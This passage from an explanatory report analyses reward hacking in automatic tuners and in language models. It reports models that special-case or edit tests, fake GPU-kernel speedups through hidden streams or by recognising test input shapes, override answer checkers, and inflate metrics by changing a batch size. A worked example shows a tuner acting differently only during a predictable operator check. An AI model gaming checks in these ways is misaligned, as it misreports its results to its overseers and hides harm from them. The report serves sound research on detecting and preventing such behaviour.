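| Always A | 10 | 10 |
| Always B | 5 | 8 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A for 60% of the time, C for 40% | 6 | 6 |

The metric and true value never rank two of the three fixed settings in opposite orders. But the mixture scores higher than B on the metric and lower in true value, so the metric and true value form a hackable pair once mixtures are available. Live tuners mix settings, at least to explore. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if every policy in the set is nearly deterministic or nearly optimal.

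In this example the reversal would probably do no lasting harm, because a tuner that keeps raising the metric ends up at A, which really is the best setting. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict.

### How much a single choice can optimize

A short menu also limits the amount of optimization, which the scaling laws measure by KL divergence. If a tuner picks from n settings with probabilities P, its KL divergence from a uniform random choice is log n − H(P), where H(P) is the entropy, or randomness, of its choice. Entropy can't be negative, so the divergence can't exceed log n. For 64 settings the limit is about 4.2 nats, the same as for keeping the best of about 170 language-model answers. Gao and colleagues' experiments went more than twice as far. Even so, the low limit is only somewhat reassuring, because the tornado answer in their riddle example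 won at only 3.6 nats, although that was a single question.

A more practical advantage of having only a few knobs is that engineers can test every setting. At an hour of traffic per setting, 64 settings take less than three days, and engineers can measure things that would be impractical to track all the time, such as whether a sample of pages is complete and correct. No one can do this for every answer a language model might give. But the advantage shrinks quickly as knobs are added. Six knobs with ten values each have a million combinations, which would take over a century to test at the same pace. The results also go out of date when the workload changes.

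### Whether a small menu can lead to catastrophe

Some theoretical work suggests that the worst outcomes of a flawed reward require a very large space of outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed proxy reward over outcomes. The paper defines catastrophe as performance below a threshold V† that lies between two baselines. The first is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. A robot running such a policy would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best expected result of an agent that knows its environment but maximizes an objective unrelated to human wishes. This can be far worse, because the agent is competent enough to rearrange the world.

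To stay above that threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

(1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under the second baseline, and D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities of heads. The quantity p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can attain.

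If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.05, then D is about 1.2 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy would need over a billion bits of information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the proxy for a coding agent that maintains a company's software would need much more. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one is unlikely to be attainable.

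A tuner with few options doesn't seem to fit these premises. The complete log of a web service's day is also one of a vast number of possible outcomes, but two days that differ by a few requests have almost the same value, so their rewards are not independent. A second theorem in the paper allows for this by grouping outcomes of equal value. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would not help much with the coding agent, since whole groups may be as hard to attain as single outcomes. It probably would help with the web service. If the groups are as broad as "fast and complete" or "fast but often failing," the tuner could bring about some of them half the time or more. With p at one half, the bound in the example drops to 2.4 bits. A low bound removes this reason to expect a catastrophe, though it doesn't prove that a good metric is easy to write.

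The menu of settings also limits how bad the second baseline can be, because a tuner cannot do worse than the worst available setting, whatever objective it maximizes. If engineers have included only tolerable settings, the gap between the two baselines is unlikely to be catastrophic.

This changes if one setting is dangerous. Suppose 63 settings give nearly the same service and the 64th crashes it. A tuner that chooses at random crashes the service one time in 64. A tuner that maximizes an arbitrary reward over "running" and "crashed" crashes it about half the time, because either outcome is equally likely to have the higher reward. So even with only 64 settings, competently pursuing the wrong objective is much more dangerous than choosing at random. But an engineer can easily fix this by removing the setting or adding a penalty for crashes.

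The risk of reward hacking therefore depends more on what the knobs control than on how many there are. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a coding agent for an energy grid earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then modifies the simulator that would have revealed the danger. A numeric tuner could not modify the simulator, but if a shutdown threshold were one of its knobs, it could loosen that threshold by changing a single number.

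Less severe failures still matter. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same team, defines harm as leaving people worse off than if they had deployed no agent. A robot that knocks over a vase is harmful by this definition, but not catastrophic. The same is true of a tuner that makes a service worse than it was with its default settings, and small controllers have caused this kind of harm in experiments.

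### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

The broadest evidence on small action spaces comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulators, none of them connected to a live system:

- In the traffic simulator, a policy controls some of the cars on a highway and sets one acceleration for each. The other cars imitate human drivers.
- In the pandemic simulator, based on data from Austin, Texas, a policy sees test results each day and can raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions. There are five levels.
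- In the blood glucose simulator, a policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, a policy flies a plane using 18 possible actions.

The team wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for these simulators. They trained neural-network policies on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the policies on the true reward. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the policies grew, and whether the fall came with a *phase transition*, a sudden change to a different kind of behavior.

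| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
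| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered true reward, four of them through a phase transition. The other four proxies did no harm in this test, and three of them measured the right things with the wrong weights. Four of the five harmful proxies left something out, replaced it with another quantity or measured it in too small an area. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but a tuner's metric usually has one of those last three flaws.

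The merging car shows how little control a policy needs to hack its reward. The true reward favored short commutes, and the proxy replaced commute time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the cars behind a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. The highway cars far outnumbered the car on the ramp, so average speed rose, but average commute time also rose because the passengers on the ramp never arrived. The team later used true reward to label 23 policies for this task, 7 of them as problematic. Their example of a safe policy had a single hidden layer of four units.

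The small networks' safety does not show that a simple tuner is safe, because stopping a car requires no complicated behavior. The larger networks were better at finding this option, but a tuner whose one knob sets the ramp's speed limit might find it just by lowering the limit and measuring a rise in average speed. Policy size may also matter less in other settings, since Gao and colleagues found that it had little effect on when overoptimization began.

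The pandemic controller had only three actions, but its behavior also changed as its network grew. The larger network imposed restrictions before intensive-care wards showed signs of an outbreak. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, so the proxy reward was high. The true reward was lower because it included the political damage from imposing restrictions without a visible reason. Many people would prefer early restrictions, so this result depends heavily on the team's choice of true reward.

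The glucose result has the same weakness. The larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, at $0.32 a unit. The team weighed this cost against the $1,350 cost of an emergency visit for low blood sugar and found the treatment more expensive overall. This result counts as a failure only if the patient needs to minimize cost.

One experiment varied something close to the number of settings on a knob. It kept the network size fixed and rounded each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. This is the most direct evidence that having fewer settings helps limit reward hacking, although it comes from one simulator. It also suggests that allowing finer settings might barely improve an operator's metric while worsening outcomes the metric doesn't measure.

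More training had a similar effect in Riverraid. With a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. A proxy that seems harmless as policies get larger may therefore still do harm when optimization runs longer, as it does in a live tuner.

Choosing a reasonable-looking metric did not prevent reward hacking either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy they examined. It was usually strongly positive, even when optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward. An operator who finds that latency and user satisfaction move together in past data knows something about how they relate under ordinary conditions, but not what happens once a tuner starts optimizing latency.

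### How small choices add up

The ceiling of log n applies to a single choice. A controller that acts repeatedly makes a new choice each time, and the KL divergence of the whole sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. A controller that chooses among three actions every five minutes makes 288 choices a day, so its divergence from a random controller can reach 288 × log 3, or about 316 nats. A day has about 10¹³⁷ possible action sequences. The cooling tuner, with roughly ten million combinations at each step, could diverge by up to about 4,600 nats a day if its choices were unrestricted.

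These totals depend on the reference. A controller that takes the same action all day also scores 316 nats against a reference that picks an action at random every five minutes, but only log 3, about 1.1 nats, against a reference that picks one action at random and sticks to it. The larger figure therefore measures how much room a controller has, and the controller may use very little of it.

A controller can use that room only if it chooses different actions in different situations. Bluefin has a single value per knob, so it can't learn to behave differently in busy and quiet hours, but a tuner that reads sensors can. If such a tuner chose among 64 configurations separately for each hour of the day, it would have 64²⁴ possible daily plans, or about 10⁴³. Skalse and colleagues' theorem for finite sets would still apply, but engineers could no longer test every plan.

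A 2026 student project from a Stanford University course on reinforcement learning shows reward hacking by a very small controller. The project used one set-up and five training runs per reward, so its results are only suggestive. The students trained a network of about 7,000 parameters to supervise a language model that repaired faulty Python programs. The network received 30 numbers, such as the share of failing tests, but never the code itself. At each step it chose one of eight actions, which included asking for an edit or a new test, running the tests and finishing. Each attempt lasted at most 20 steps.

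The controller solved about 78% of 29 held-out problems when its reward was 1 for finishing with all tests passed, minus a small penalty for computing costs. The students then tried a *shaping reward*, which adds small rewards for steps that should lead to success. For example, a new valid test earned 0.05, plus another 0.10 if it caught an existing bug. None of the five controllers trained this way solved any of the problems.

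Their behavior explains why. They ran tests on 31% of steps and chose to finish on 4%, compared with 8% and 19% for the controllers penalized for using compute. Their average attempt grew from about 5 steps to 14.5. Four of the five had reached success rates of 80% to 90% early in training, on a smaller set of problems, before they lost the ability to finish. This collapse happened even though the students had already closed one loophole by rewarding only one test run after each edit.

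This was partly a failure to learn, since a better controller could have collected the extra reward and then finished. The score may have been exactly zero because the evaluation runs were deterministic, and a controller that always takes its most likely action will never take one with a 4% probability.

We can also check the KL argument against the students' figures. A uniform choice among eight actions has an entropy of 2.08 nats, and the shaped controllers' choices late in training had an average entropy of 1.84. The controllers had therefore moved about 0.24 nats per decision from random choice, or roughly 3.5 nats over an average attempt. That was enough to change their behavior, though it is less than the 4.2 nats available to a tuner that chooses once from 64 settings.

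The design of the reward seems to matter at least as much as the size of the controller. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) analyzed 15,247 training episodes in 15 simulated environments. The study varied the reward and found that its density (how often the agent receives it) and its agreement with the true objective both significantly affected how often automated detectors found reward hacking. An operator who gives a tuner extra reward for intermediate signs of good service is making the same kind of change.

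### When one choice is enough

Reward hacking doesn't require a sequence of actions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a simulated bandit with eight actions and no changing state, where the two actions with the highest proxy rewards have negative true rewards. The researchers built the example to produce reward hacking, so it shows that eight options can be enough, but not how often the options in a real system include actions like these.

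The web service from earlier in the report needs only two options. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests an hour. The server answers 900 of them in 50 milliseconds and the other 100, which need a slow database search, in 500 milliseconds. The average is

(900 × 50 + 100 × 500) / 1,000 = 95 milliseconds.

Now suppose the tuner can set the request timeout to either one second or 100 milliseconds. With the shorter timeout, the server abandons all 100 slow requests and returns errors. The improvement in latency depends on which replies the metric counts, but every version improves:

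| Measure | One-second timeout | 100-millisecond timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Average latency of successful requests | 95 ms | 50 ms |
| Average latency of all replies | 95 ms | 55 ms |
| P95 latency of all replies | 500 ms | 100 ms |
| Failed requests | 0% | 10% |

A tuner that measures latency will choose the short timeout, and a tenth of requests will fail. The KL divergence of this choice from a random choice between the two settings is log 2, or about 0.7 nats.

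Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how much users dislike errors compared with waiting. If an error is as bad as a wait of c milliseconds, the average effective wait per request is 45 + 0.1c under the short timeout and 95 under the long one. The short timeout is better only if c is below 500, which means users would rather see an error than wait half a second. That might be true for an advertisement, where a late answer is useless, but it almost certainly isn't for a page that someone has asked for.

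Changing a single number can be enough to produce reward hacking, as a case outside live tuning shows. *RecEvolve* (2026) describes a language-model agent that tries to improve a recommendation system. The system's model learns to pick the right item from among the other items in the same batch of data. In an exploratory session, the agent cut the batch size from about 8,000 to 1,000. The metrics improved because the model had about an eighth as many wrong items to reject, but its recommendations were no better. People noticed and reversed the change. A simple numeric tuner that controlled batch size and was rewarded on the same metrics would presumably have made the same change.

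Published designs for *autoscalers*, tuners that adjust how many copies of a service run or how much computing power it gets, suggest that some teams guard against this less than others. The reward in *MSARS* (2024) combines response time with resource use and has no separate term for failed requests. *Learning to Remember* (2026) adds a term for the share of requests that succeed, but changing its weight by half affects the average reward only about a quarter as much as the same change to the latency weight. With a reward like this, a tuner that could change the timeout might still accept some failures in exchange for speed. *Genetic Programming for Self-Adaptive Auto-Scaling of Microservices* (2026) requires that 90% of requests get a response within 500 milliseconds and, separately, that more than 95% succeed. The short timeout in the example would violate the second requirement.

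None of these autoscalers is described as controlling the timeout, but an autoscaler can also let requests fail by providing too few resources. *A Deep Recurrent-Reinforcement Learning Method for Intelligent AutoScaling of Serverless Functions* (2023) compares several learned autoscalers for small cloud programs that run on demand. One consistently used fewer resources than the others, and the paper connects this to its training, in which it could earn a higher reward in periods when it served fewer requests. In the evaluation, an average of 66% of its requests succeeded, compared with 85% for the best autoscaler. But another autoscaler, for which the paper reports no such pattern, reached only 67%, so the first one's low success rate could be due to either poor learning or reward hacking.

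## What is a tuner's counterpart of special-casing the tests?

For most tuners, the counterpart of special-casing the tests is overfitting, in which the tuner drifts toward settings that do well on what its operators measure but badly on what they don't. A coding model can go further and write a program that recognizes the test and behaves differently during it. Most tuners cannot do this, although one that reads sensors could learn to do something similar.

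### What special-casing needs

Suppose a model must write a function that says whether a number is prime, and the visible tests use 7, 10 and 13. A program that answers "yes" for 7 and 13 and "no" for everything else will pass. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this behavior under three conditions. The check must cover a limited set of cases that the model can see or guess. The model's available actions must let it treat those cases differently from others, or alter the check. The reward must depend only on passing.

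*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models take such shortcuts when the tests contradict the written instructions. The researchers either changed the expected result of one test or added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. Each model could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed.

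On repairs to real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one changed test and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On short, self-contained problems with one changed test, it passed 2.9%. These figures include other kinds of cheating besides special-casing, such as editing the tests, redefining equality so that every comparison succeeds, and counting how often a test has called the program and changing the answers accordingly. On the software repairs with one changed test, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tests, while Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited them.

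Hiding the tests, which removed one of the three conditions, cut cheating almost to zero, though the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented editing but not special-casing. Stricter instructions also reduced cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the short problems with conflicting tests under loose instructions, and on 1% under strict ones. A numeric tuner doesn't follow instructions, so stricter wording can't restrain it.

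Models also take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, and recorded every command and file they used. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the set-up in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The two models share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, whereas R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning from the start. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison links reinforcement learning with hacking but does not isolate its effect.

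R1-Zero mostly faked the results of skipped steps or tampered with the evaluation, so these rates don't measure special-casing specifically. They also aren't directly comparable to the 76% from impossible tasks, which measures something different. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers across papers when differences in protocol changed what the numbers measured.

R1-Zero's exploit rate was highest, at 15.8%, on the jobs that involved making programs faster. In one reasoning trace that Thaman quotes, a model planned to change the number of iterations in a speed test because that would improve the reported speedup without making the code much faster. An iteration count is a number, so a tuner that controlled it could do the same.

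Models can also carry the habit from training to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a setting where they could override the function that checked their answers, and then gave them ordinary programming problems. One model, Qwen3-8B, hacked 3% of these problems after learning from examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. It hacked them by writing the visible tests' answers into its code, a different trick from the one available in training.

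But reinforcement learning does not always produce hacking quickly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Models from the same Qwen 3 family learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that a weak test had missed. A system can make that kind of error without recognizing the test, and it is the kind a tuner is most likely to make.

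### When training favors wrong answers that pass

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such errors make a policy worse. Their model has an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness falls at the same time whenever

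p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p).

The left side is the correctness lost as the wrong share of accepted answers rises, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more answers. For example, suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers (p) and 30% of those are wrong (q). If p rises by one percentage point and q by two, the policy gains about 0.7 points of correctness from the first change and loses about 1.2 from the second. The reward rises by one point while correctness falls by about half a point.

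Another result in the paper says when q itself grows. For correct answers (G), wrong but accepted answers (H) and rejected answers (N), let s be the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make that group more likely. The wrong share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors wrong accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative. It reflects the reward that wrong accepted answers already earn, so the more common they are, the more training strengthens them.

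Moya and colleagues tested this in contextual bandits, where a policy sees a description of the situation, makes one choice and receives a reward. When 10% of accepted choices were wrong at the start, correctness improved with training. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They found a similar decline in a small language model whose checker read only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

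The bandit contains no language, so the decline does not require a policy that understands what a test is, and a tuner could show it too. The experiment does not establish how often this happens in real tuners, because the researchers chose how common the wrong choices were at the start. They also used a fixed checker that gave only a pass or a fail, whereas a tuner receives noisy numbers from a changing system.

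The formula can still be applied by hand to simple tuners if "accepted" means that latency met a target. For example, a tuner might choose among three settings: one that is good, one that meets the target but harms users, and one that is too slow. If the tuner keeps a separate preference score for each setting and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the condition reduces to q > ½. The harmful setting then gains on the good one only if the tuner already picks it more often.

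A sliding knob behaves differently because neighboring settings become more likely together. Let the tuner draw each trial from a normal distribution around its current cache size. In the example web service, caches that are too slow might average 2 gigabytes, good ones 6, and ones large enough to serve many out-of-date pages 10. Apart from a constant factor, the expression is

(10 − 6)(6 − 2) + q(10 − 6)² = 16 + 16q.

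This is positive for any q, so the harmful share always grows. Raising the cache size to get away from slow settings also moves the tuner toward out-of-date pages. For another knob, the harmful settings might lie between the slow and the good ones, with averages of 2 for slow, 4 for harmful and 8 for good. The expression is then −24 + 16q, which is always negative, so the harmful share shrinks. So for a single knob, the order of the settings can matter more than how common the harmful ones are at first.

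### False speedups on real hardware

Language models that write *GPU kernels* are closer to tuners, because their reward depends partly on running time measured on real hardware. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs a computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a common benchmark, has 250 kernel-writing tasks. Each kernel must match the results of a reference version written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and is scored on how much faster it runs than that version.

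In February 2025, Sakana AI claimed that its automated kernel writer produced speedups of 10 to 100 times. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that some of these kernels were bogus because the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged the exploit after outside analysts failed to verify its results. Later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gave examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

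The clearest count of timing exploits comes from *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model with measured speed as its reward. KernelBench timed only the main stream (a stream is a queue of work for the processor). The model learned to run work in other streams, so timing stopped before that work had finished. In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) did this, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. Telling the model not to cheat was not enough, so the team changed the timing code to include the work in every stream.

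They also controlled carefully for measurement noise. Each kernel had a processor to itself and ran in random order with the reference version for 30 minutes. The team divided the readings into seven groups, took the median of the group averages and discarded results that varied too much between groups. These steps could not expose work on a hidden stream, because it produces the same false reading every time.

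A kernel can also special-case the tests in the full sense, by recognizing the test inputs and skipping the real computation only for them. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that GPT-5.5 wrote for a task that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive. If an input had the shape used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. For any other shape, it did the computation properly.

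Zhang and colleagues retested every kernel on inputs they had enlarged, shrunk or made negative. They also turned on a fast mode for matrix multiplication in PyTorch, which takes a single command but was off in the original benchmark. With both corrections, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. The faster baseline alone affected 21.2% of problems, and the new inputs alone 11.6%. Some of that 11.6% may be ordinary bugs, since the team also found kernels with numerically unstable formulas. Much of the apparent gain was therefore due to a slow baseline. Reports on tuners have a similar weakness if they measure gains over a poor default configuration.

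Other exploits avoid the work of writing a kernel. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that copied the PyTorch reference and earned the reward for a correct answer with no speedup. Its developers then gave zero reward to any kernel that called PyTorch's ready-made operations. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs that defined a kernel but never ran it. These exploits evade the requirement to write new code, a requirement that a numeric tuner doesn't have.

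The table lists exploits that target the clock or the correctness check, using examples from Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with hardware limits. The last column is an inference about numeric tuners.

| Exploit | Correction | Could a knob do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the work on a stream the clock ignores | Wait for all streams, or ban extra ones | Yes, if a setting moves work into the background |
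| Compute the result only when the correctness check reads it | Require a finished result before the clock stops | Yes, if a setting delays work until someone needs the result |
| Return a stored result from an earlier run | Use new inputs and memory addresses each time | Yes, if a setting turns on the storing of results |
| Calculate with less precise numbers | Tighten the allowed error | Yes, if precision is a setting |
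| Recognize the test's input shape | Change the input values | No, unless the tuner's policy reads the input |
| Replace the timing function | Check that the function has not changed | No |

It isn't always clear that an exploit was intended. *SOL-ExecBench* describes a kernel that recorded its operations once and replayed the recording during timing. The first run gave the correct result, but the recording was empty because of how the software handled streams, so the timed runs did almost nothing. This could easily have begun as a programming error that stood out for its excellent score. A tuner can find a measurement fault in the same way, by trying settings and keeping the ones that score well.

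One can detect some false measurements without knowing the exploit by checking them against physical limits. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how to calculate such a limit for each task. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. A processor that performs at most 990 trillion operations a second needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, so any faster reading must be wrong. A cooling plant or a disk also has physical limits, but a tuner that improves its metric by harming users usually stays well within them.

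### Fitting the benchmark workload

For an offline tuner that repeatedly replays one benchmark, the benchmark is the counterpart of the visible tests. Suppose the example web service has 2 gigabytes of memory to divide between its page cache and its database. A cached page takes 5 milliseconds to serve. The benchmark repeatedly requests the same 2 gigabytes of pages in a fixed order. If the cache discards the least recently used page and is even slightly too small, it gets no hits, because it always discards a page shortly before the benchmark requests it again. At 2 gigabytes, every request is a hit. Real visitors request a much wider range of pages, so the larger cache helps them only a little. Giving the database half the memory cuts the time to build a page from 95 milliseconds to 55.

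| Setting | Share of hits with real visitors | Average latency on the benchmark | Average latency with real visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All memory for the cache | 40% | 5 ms | 59 ms |
| Half for the cache, half for the database | 30% | 55 ms | 40 ms |

On the benchmark, the tuner will choose the larger cache, which is about 50% slower for real visitors. It has fitted a pattern in the benchmark that real traffic lacks. It hasn't recognized the benchmark, because it has had no other traffic to compare it with.

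The figures in this example are invented. The closest measurement on a tuner comes from Freischuetz and colleagues' PostgreSQL study, but it concerns a different change, the loss of performance when configurations moved to new machines. The evidence from language models is more direct. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents repeatedly improved programs using public tasks, while other tasks were held back. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the public score without improving results on the held-back tasks, and on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, 46.8% did. All of these count as reward hacking under the paper's definition, but that definition also covers honest changes that happened to suit only the public tasks.

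The share of such optimizations rose from 26.4% to 57.8% as the agents went from 10 steps to 100. A tuner that replays a fixed benchmark might show a similar rise. An online tuner is less exposed because it keeps receiving new traffic. But it can still tune itself to an unusual period, such as a quiet holiday week, and then perform badly when normal traffic returns.

### Costs outside the measurement window

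A setting may also look good because the slowdown it causes comes after the measurement ends. Databases can often postpone regular maintenance, such as clearing out old versions of records. Under one setting, a database might do this maintenance continuously and handle a steady 1,000 transactions a second. Under another, it might postpone the maintenance, handle 1,100 a second for five hours, and then slow to 400 for an hour while it catches up. The second setting averages about 983 over the six hours, so the first is better, but a measurement that ended within the first five hours would favor the second.

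An offline tuner that tests each setting for an hour on a freshly restored database will favor settings that postpone work, because no trial lasts long enough to include the slow hour when that work gets done. A live tuner will eventually reach that hour, but by then it may have switched to a steady setting that does work as it arises. The poor reading then counts against the steady setting, even though the previous setting left the work behind. This error occurs because the tuner attributes each reading to the setting in force at the time, not because it is deliberately hiding the slowdown.

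Measuring over the whole cycle solves the problem. SelfTune's reward covers a full day, which would include several of these six-hour cycles. The cooling tuner's networks predict energy use only 15 minutes ahead, so its search can't account for extra energy use after that, though its limits may prevent some of it. Because Luo and colleagues' live tests alternated the two controllers daily, any extra energy use that the tuner delayed past the end of its day would have been counted against the old controller. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened on a large scale, but the daily comparison alone could not rule it out.

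Very short measurement windows cause another error. Many of KernelBench's original tasks finished within microseconds, and the fixed time needed to start a kernel could make up most of the measured time, so differences between good and bad kernels almost disappeared. The benchmark's developers enlarged the tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The task that replaces negative numbers with zero went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. A tuner that measures for too short a time may likewise optimize the start-up time of its trials.

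### Speed in exchange for safety

Some settings increase speed by removing a protection that the metric doesn't measure. Before completing a transaction, PostgreSQL normally waits for the disk to confirm that the record is stored. Turning off its *fsync* setting skips the step that forces data onto the disk. Transactions then finish sooner, but a power failure can corrupt the database beyond repair.

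If the disk takes 2 milliseconds to confirm a transaction and the rest of the transaction takes 1, not waiting for the confirmation triples the speed of each connection. The tuner will measure this gain immediately but is unlikely ever to measure the harm, which is data lost in a crash. For a server that crashes once every two years, a one-hour trial has about a 1 in 17,500 chance of including a crash, and even then a latency metric would not count the lost data. More measurement doesn't help in practice, and the tuner doesn't need to be able to detect a check, because the unsafe setting already scores better on the ordinary metric.

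Using less precise arithmetic in GPU kernels is a similar trade-off. It runs faster, and it passes the correctness check if the allowed error is large enough. Measuring only speed also misses memory use. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch.

An engineer can keep a setting such as fsync off the tuner's list, which removes this risk. Other settings are harder to classify. PostgreSQL periodically writes changed data from memory to disk, an operation called a checkpoint. Longer gaps between checkpoints reduce disk work, but the database then takes longer to recover from a crash. A moderate gap is sensible but a very long one may not be, so the engineer has to decide in advance how long a recovery is acceptable and limit the range accordingly.

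### When a tuner can recognize the check

A tuner comes closest to true special-casing when it reads sensors and its operators run a check at a predictable time. In the timeout example, the long timeout gives a P95 latency of 500 milliseconds, and the short one gives 100 but fails a tenth of requests. Each hour the tuner loses one point of reward per millisecond of latency. At 3 a.m. every day, the operators also check whether pages are complete and subtract a penalty if they find failures. The table gives the total daily reward under a small penalty and a large one.

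| Policy | Penalty of 1,000 | Penalty of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Long timeout all day | −12,000 | −12,000 |
| Short timeout all day | −3,400 | −12,400 |
| Long timeout at 3 a.m., short otherwise | −2,800 | −2,800 |

A tuner like Bluefin keeps a single value per knob, so it can't follow the third policy. The short timeout earns it more reward under the small penalty, but the long timeout earns more under the large one, so a large enough penalty can correct its behavior.

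A tuner that reads the time of day can do better under both penalties by using the long timeout only during the check. It could learn this by trial and error, because the rounds with a penalty fall at different hours from those without one. Any other reading that changes during the check, such as an unusual pattern of requests, would also work. This resembles GPT-5.5's kernel, which behaved differently when given the test's input shape, although the tuner would have no concept of a test.

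This result comes from a calculation rather than from observing a deployed tuner. The calculation also suggests that the behavior would stop being advantageous if the operators made the same daily check at an unpredictable hour. The large penalty would then lower the short timeout's score by an average of about 417 points an hour, slightly more than the 400 it gains in speed.

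## Does acting on a real system expose reward hacking or hide it?

Acting on a real system exposes a reward hack when the harm soon shows up in something people measure, but it can hide one when the harm comes late, goes unrecorded or falls on someone whom the reward doesn't account for. Sometimes users' reactions to a bad change even raise the rewarded metric.

A tuner might hack less on a real system because it has no simulator to exploit. Agents trained in simulators often exploit errors in the simulated physics or the scoring. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay on reinforcement learning outside the laboratory, partly supports this view. The essay says some of the most extreme exploits are prevented because physical machines respond much more slowly than software. But it expects exploits in digital systems, where the simulator and the real environment are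 the same thing and feedback arrives almost at once. Databases and job schedulers are digital in this sense, and physical hardware also has loopholes.

### The circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. A computer could connect ten transistors on a circuit board in different ways through a matrix of switches. An evolutionary algorithm tried many wirings, kept those with the best scores and varied them at random. Every score came from measurements of the physical circuit.

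The target was a transistor circuit that oscillated 25,000 times a second. In early trials, Layzell rewarded only true oscillation, but a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the search had nothing to improve. He therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. With this reward, 10 of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

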